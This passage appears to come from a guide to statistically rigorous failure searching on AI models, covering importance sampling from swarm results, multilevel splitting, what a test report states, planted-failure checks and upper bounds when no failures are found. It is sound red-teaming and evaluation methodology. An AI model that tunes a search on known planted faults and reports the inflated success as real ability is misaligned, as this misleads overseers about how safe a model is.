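A swarm's results can help to choose q for importance sampling. Wu and Hilton note that any method of searching for failures can become an importance sampler if the tester can calculate the ratios p/q. The tester usually can't calculate them for the swarm's own queries, because each position depends on the whole history of the search. The tester should therefore stop the swarm, define a fixed distribution around the confirmed failures, draw new inputs from it, and leave the swarm's queries out of the estimate.

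The main risk is that the swarm has missed a kind of failure. Suppose it found one that occurs once in 100,000 uses and missed another that occurs nine times in 100,000, so the true failure rate is one in 10,000. If the tester samples only inputs near the known failure, the estimate will be about a tenth of the true rate, no matter how many samples they take.

Mixing in ordinary inputs removes this bias on average, but most single estimates will still be too low. With 2,000 draws, half from each source, the ordinary half has a 91% chance of containing no example of the missed failure, in which case the estimate is again about a tenth of the true rate. In most of the other cases, one example appears with a weight of 2 and raises the estimate to about ten times the true rate. The tester should therefore report the two halves separately and treat the part from known failures as a lower estimate.

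The first population in multilevel splitting has to come from the distribution of use, not from the swarm's failures. Otherwise, the share that passes the first level doesn't estimate how often inputs in use would pass it. The swarm's results can still show which score leads towards failures, and the tester can use that score to set the levels.

### What the test report should state

A reader needs enough detail to repeat the search and to see what it could not have found. The report should give:

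- the search space, including bounds, lists of options and constraints, and the model's version and the dates of the test
- the definition of a failure, the judge, and the judge's measured error rates
- the query budget per case, with tuning, repeated replies and confirmation counted separately
- the number of runs, their random seeds and the results of every run, including the failed ones
- the results of random search and repeated hill climbs on the same cases and budget
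- the number of flagged inputs, how many people confirmed, how many distinct failures these represent and how often each one recurred in new replies.

If the search used several components, the report should also give the results without each one. In a second experiment, Riegler and colleagues planted nine faults in a small program. A small language model combined with hand-written detection rules and test inputs found all nine. Without the hand-written parts, the model triggered none of them, so it would have been badly misleading to credit the model with finding all nine.

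An empty result shows only that these searches, with these settings and this budget, found no confirmed failure in this search space. Failures may still exist there or among inputs outside the bounds or lists. An empty result is more informative if the same search can find a known failure. To check this, the tester can place a small program between the search and the model. The program returns a failing output for a few chosen inputs, with scores that rise as candidates approach them. If the search finds these planted failures in 18 of 20 runs, it would probably find real failures that are about as rare and have similar scores around them. The planted failures should be new, because a search tuned on them will look better than it is. Riegler and colleagues repeatedly adjusted their system against the same nine faults, and they warn against treating its perfect score as a measure of ability.

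If a swarm search finds no failures, only its random starting positions can be used to calculate an upper limit on how common failures are. Ten runs with 40 independent, uniformly drawn starting candidates each provide 400 draws. If none of these fail, the upper limit on the fraction of the search space that fails is about 0.75%. A limit on the failure rate in real use requires a separate sample of ordinary traffic. For example, 3,000 such messages with no detected failures support a limit of 0.1%, or 0.17% if the judge misses 40% of real failures.
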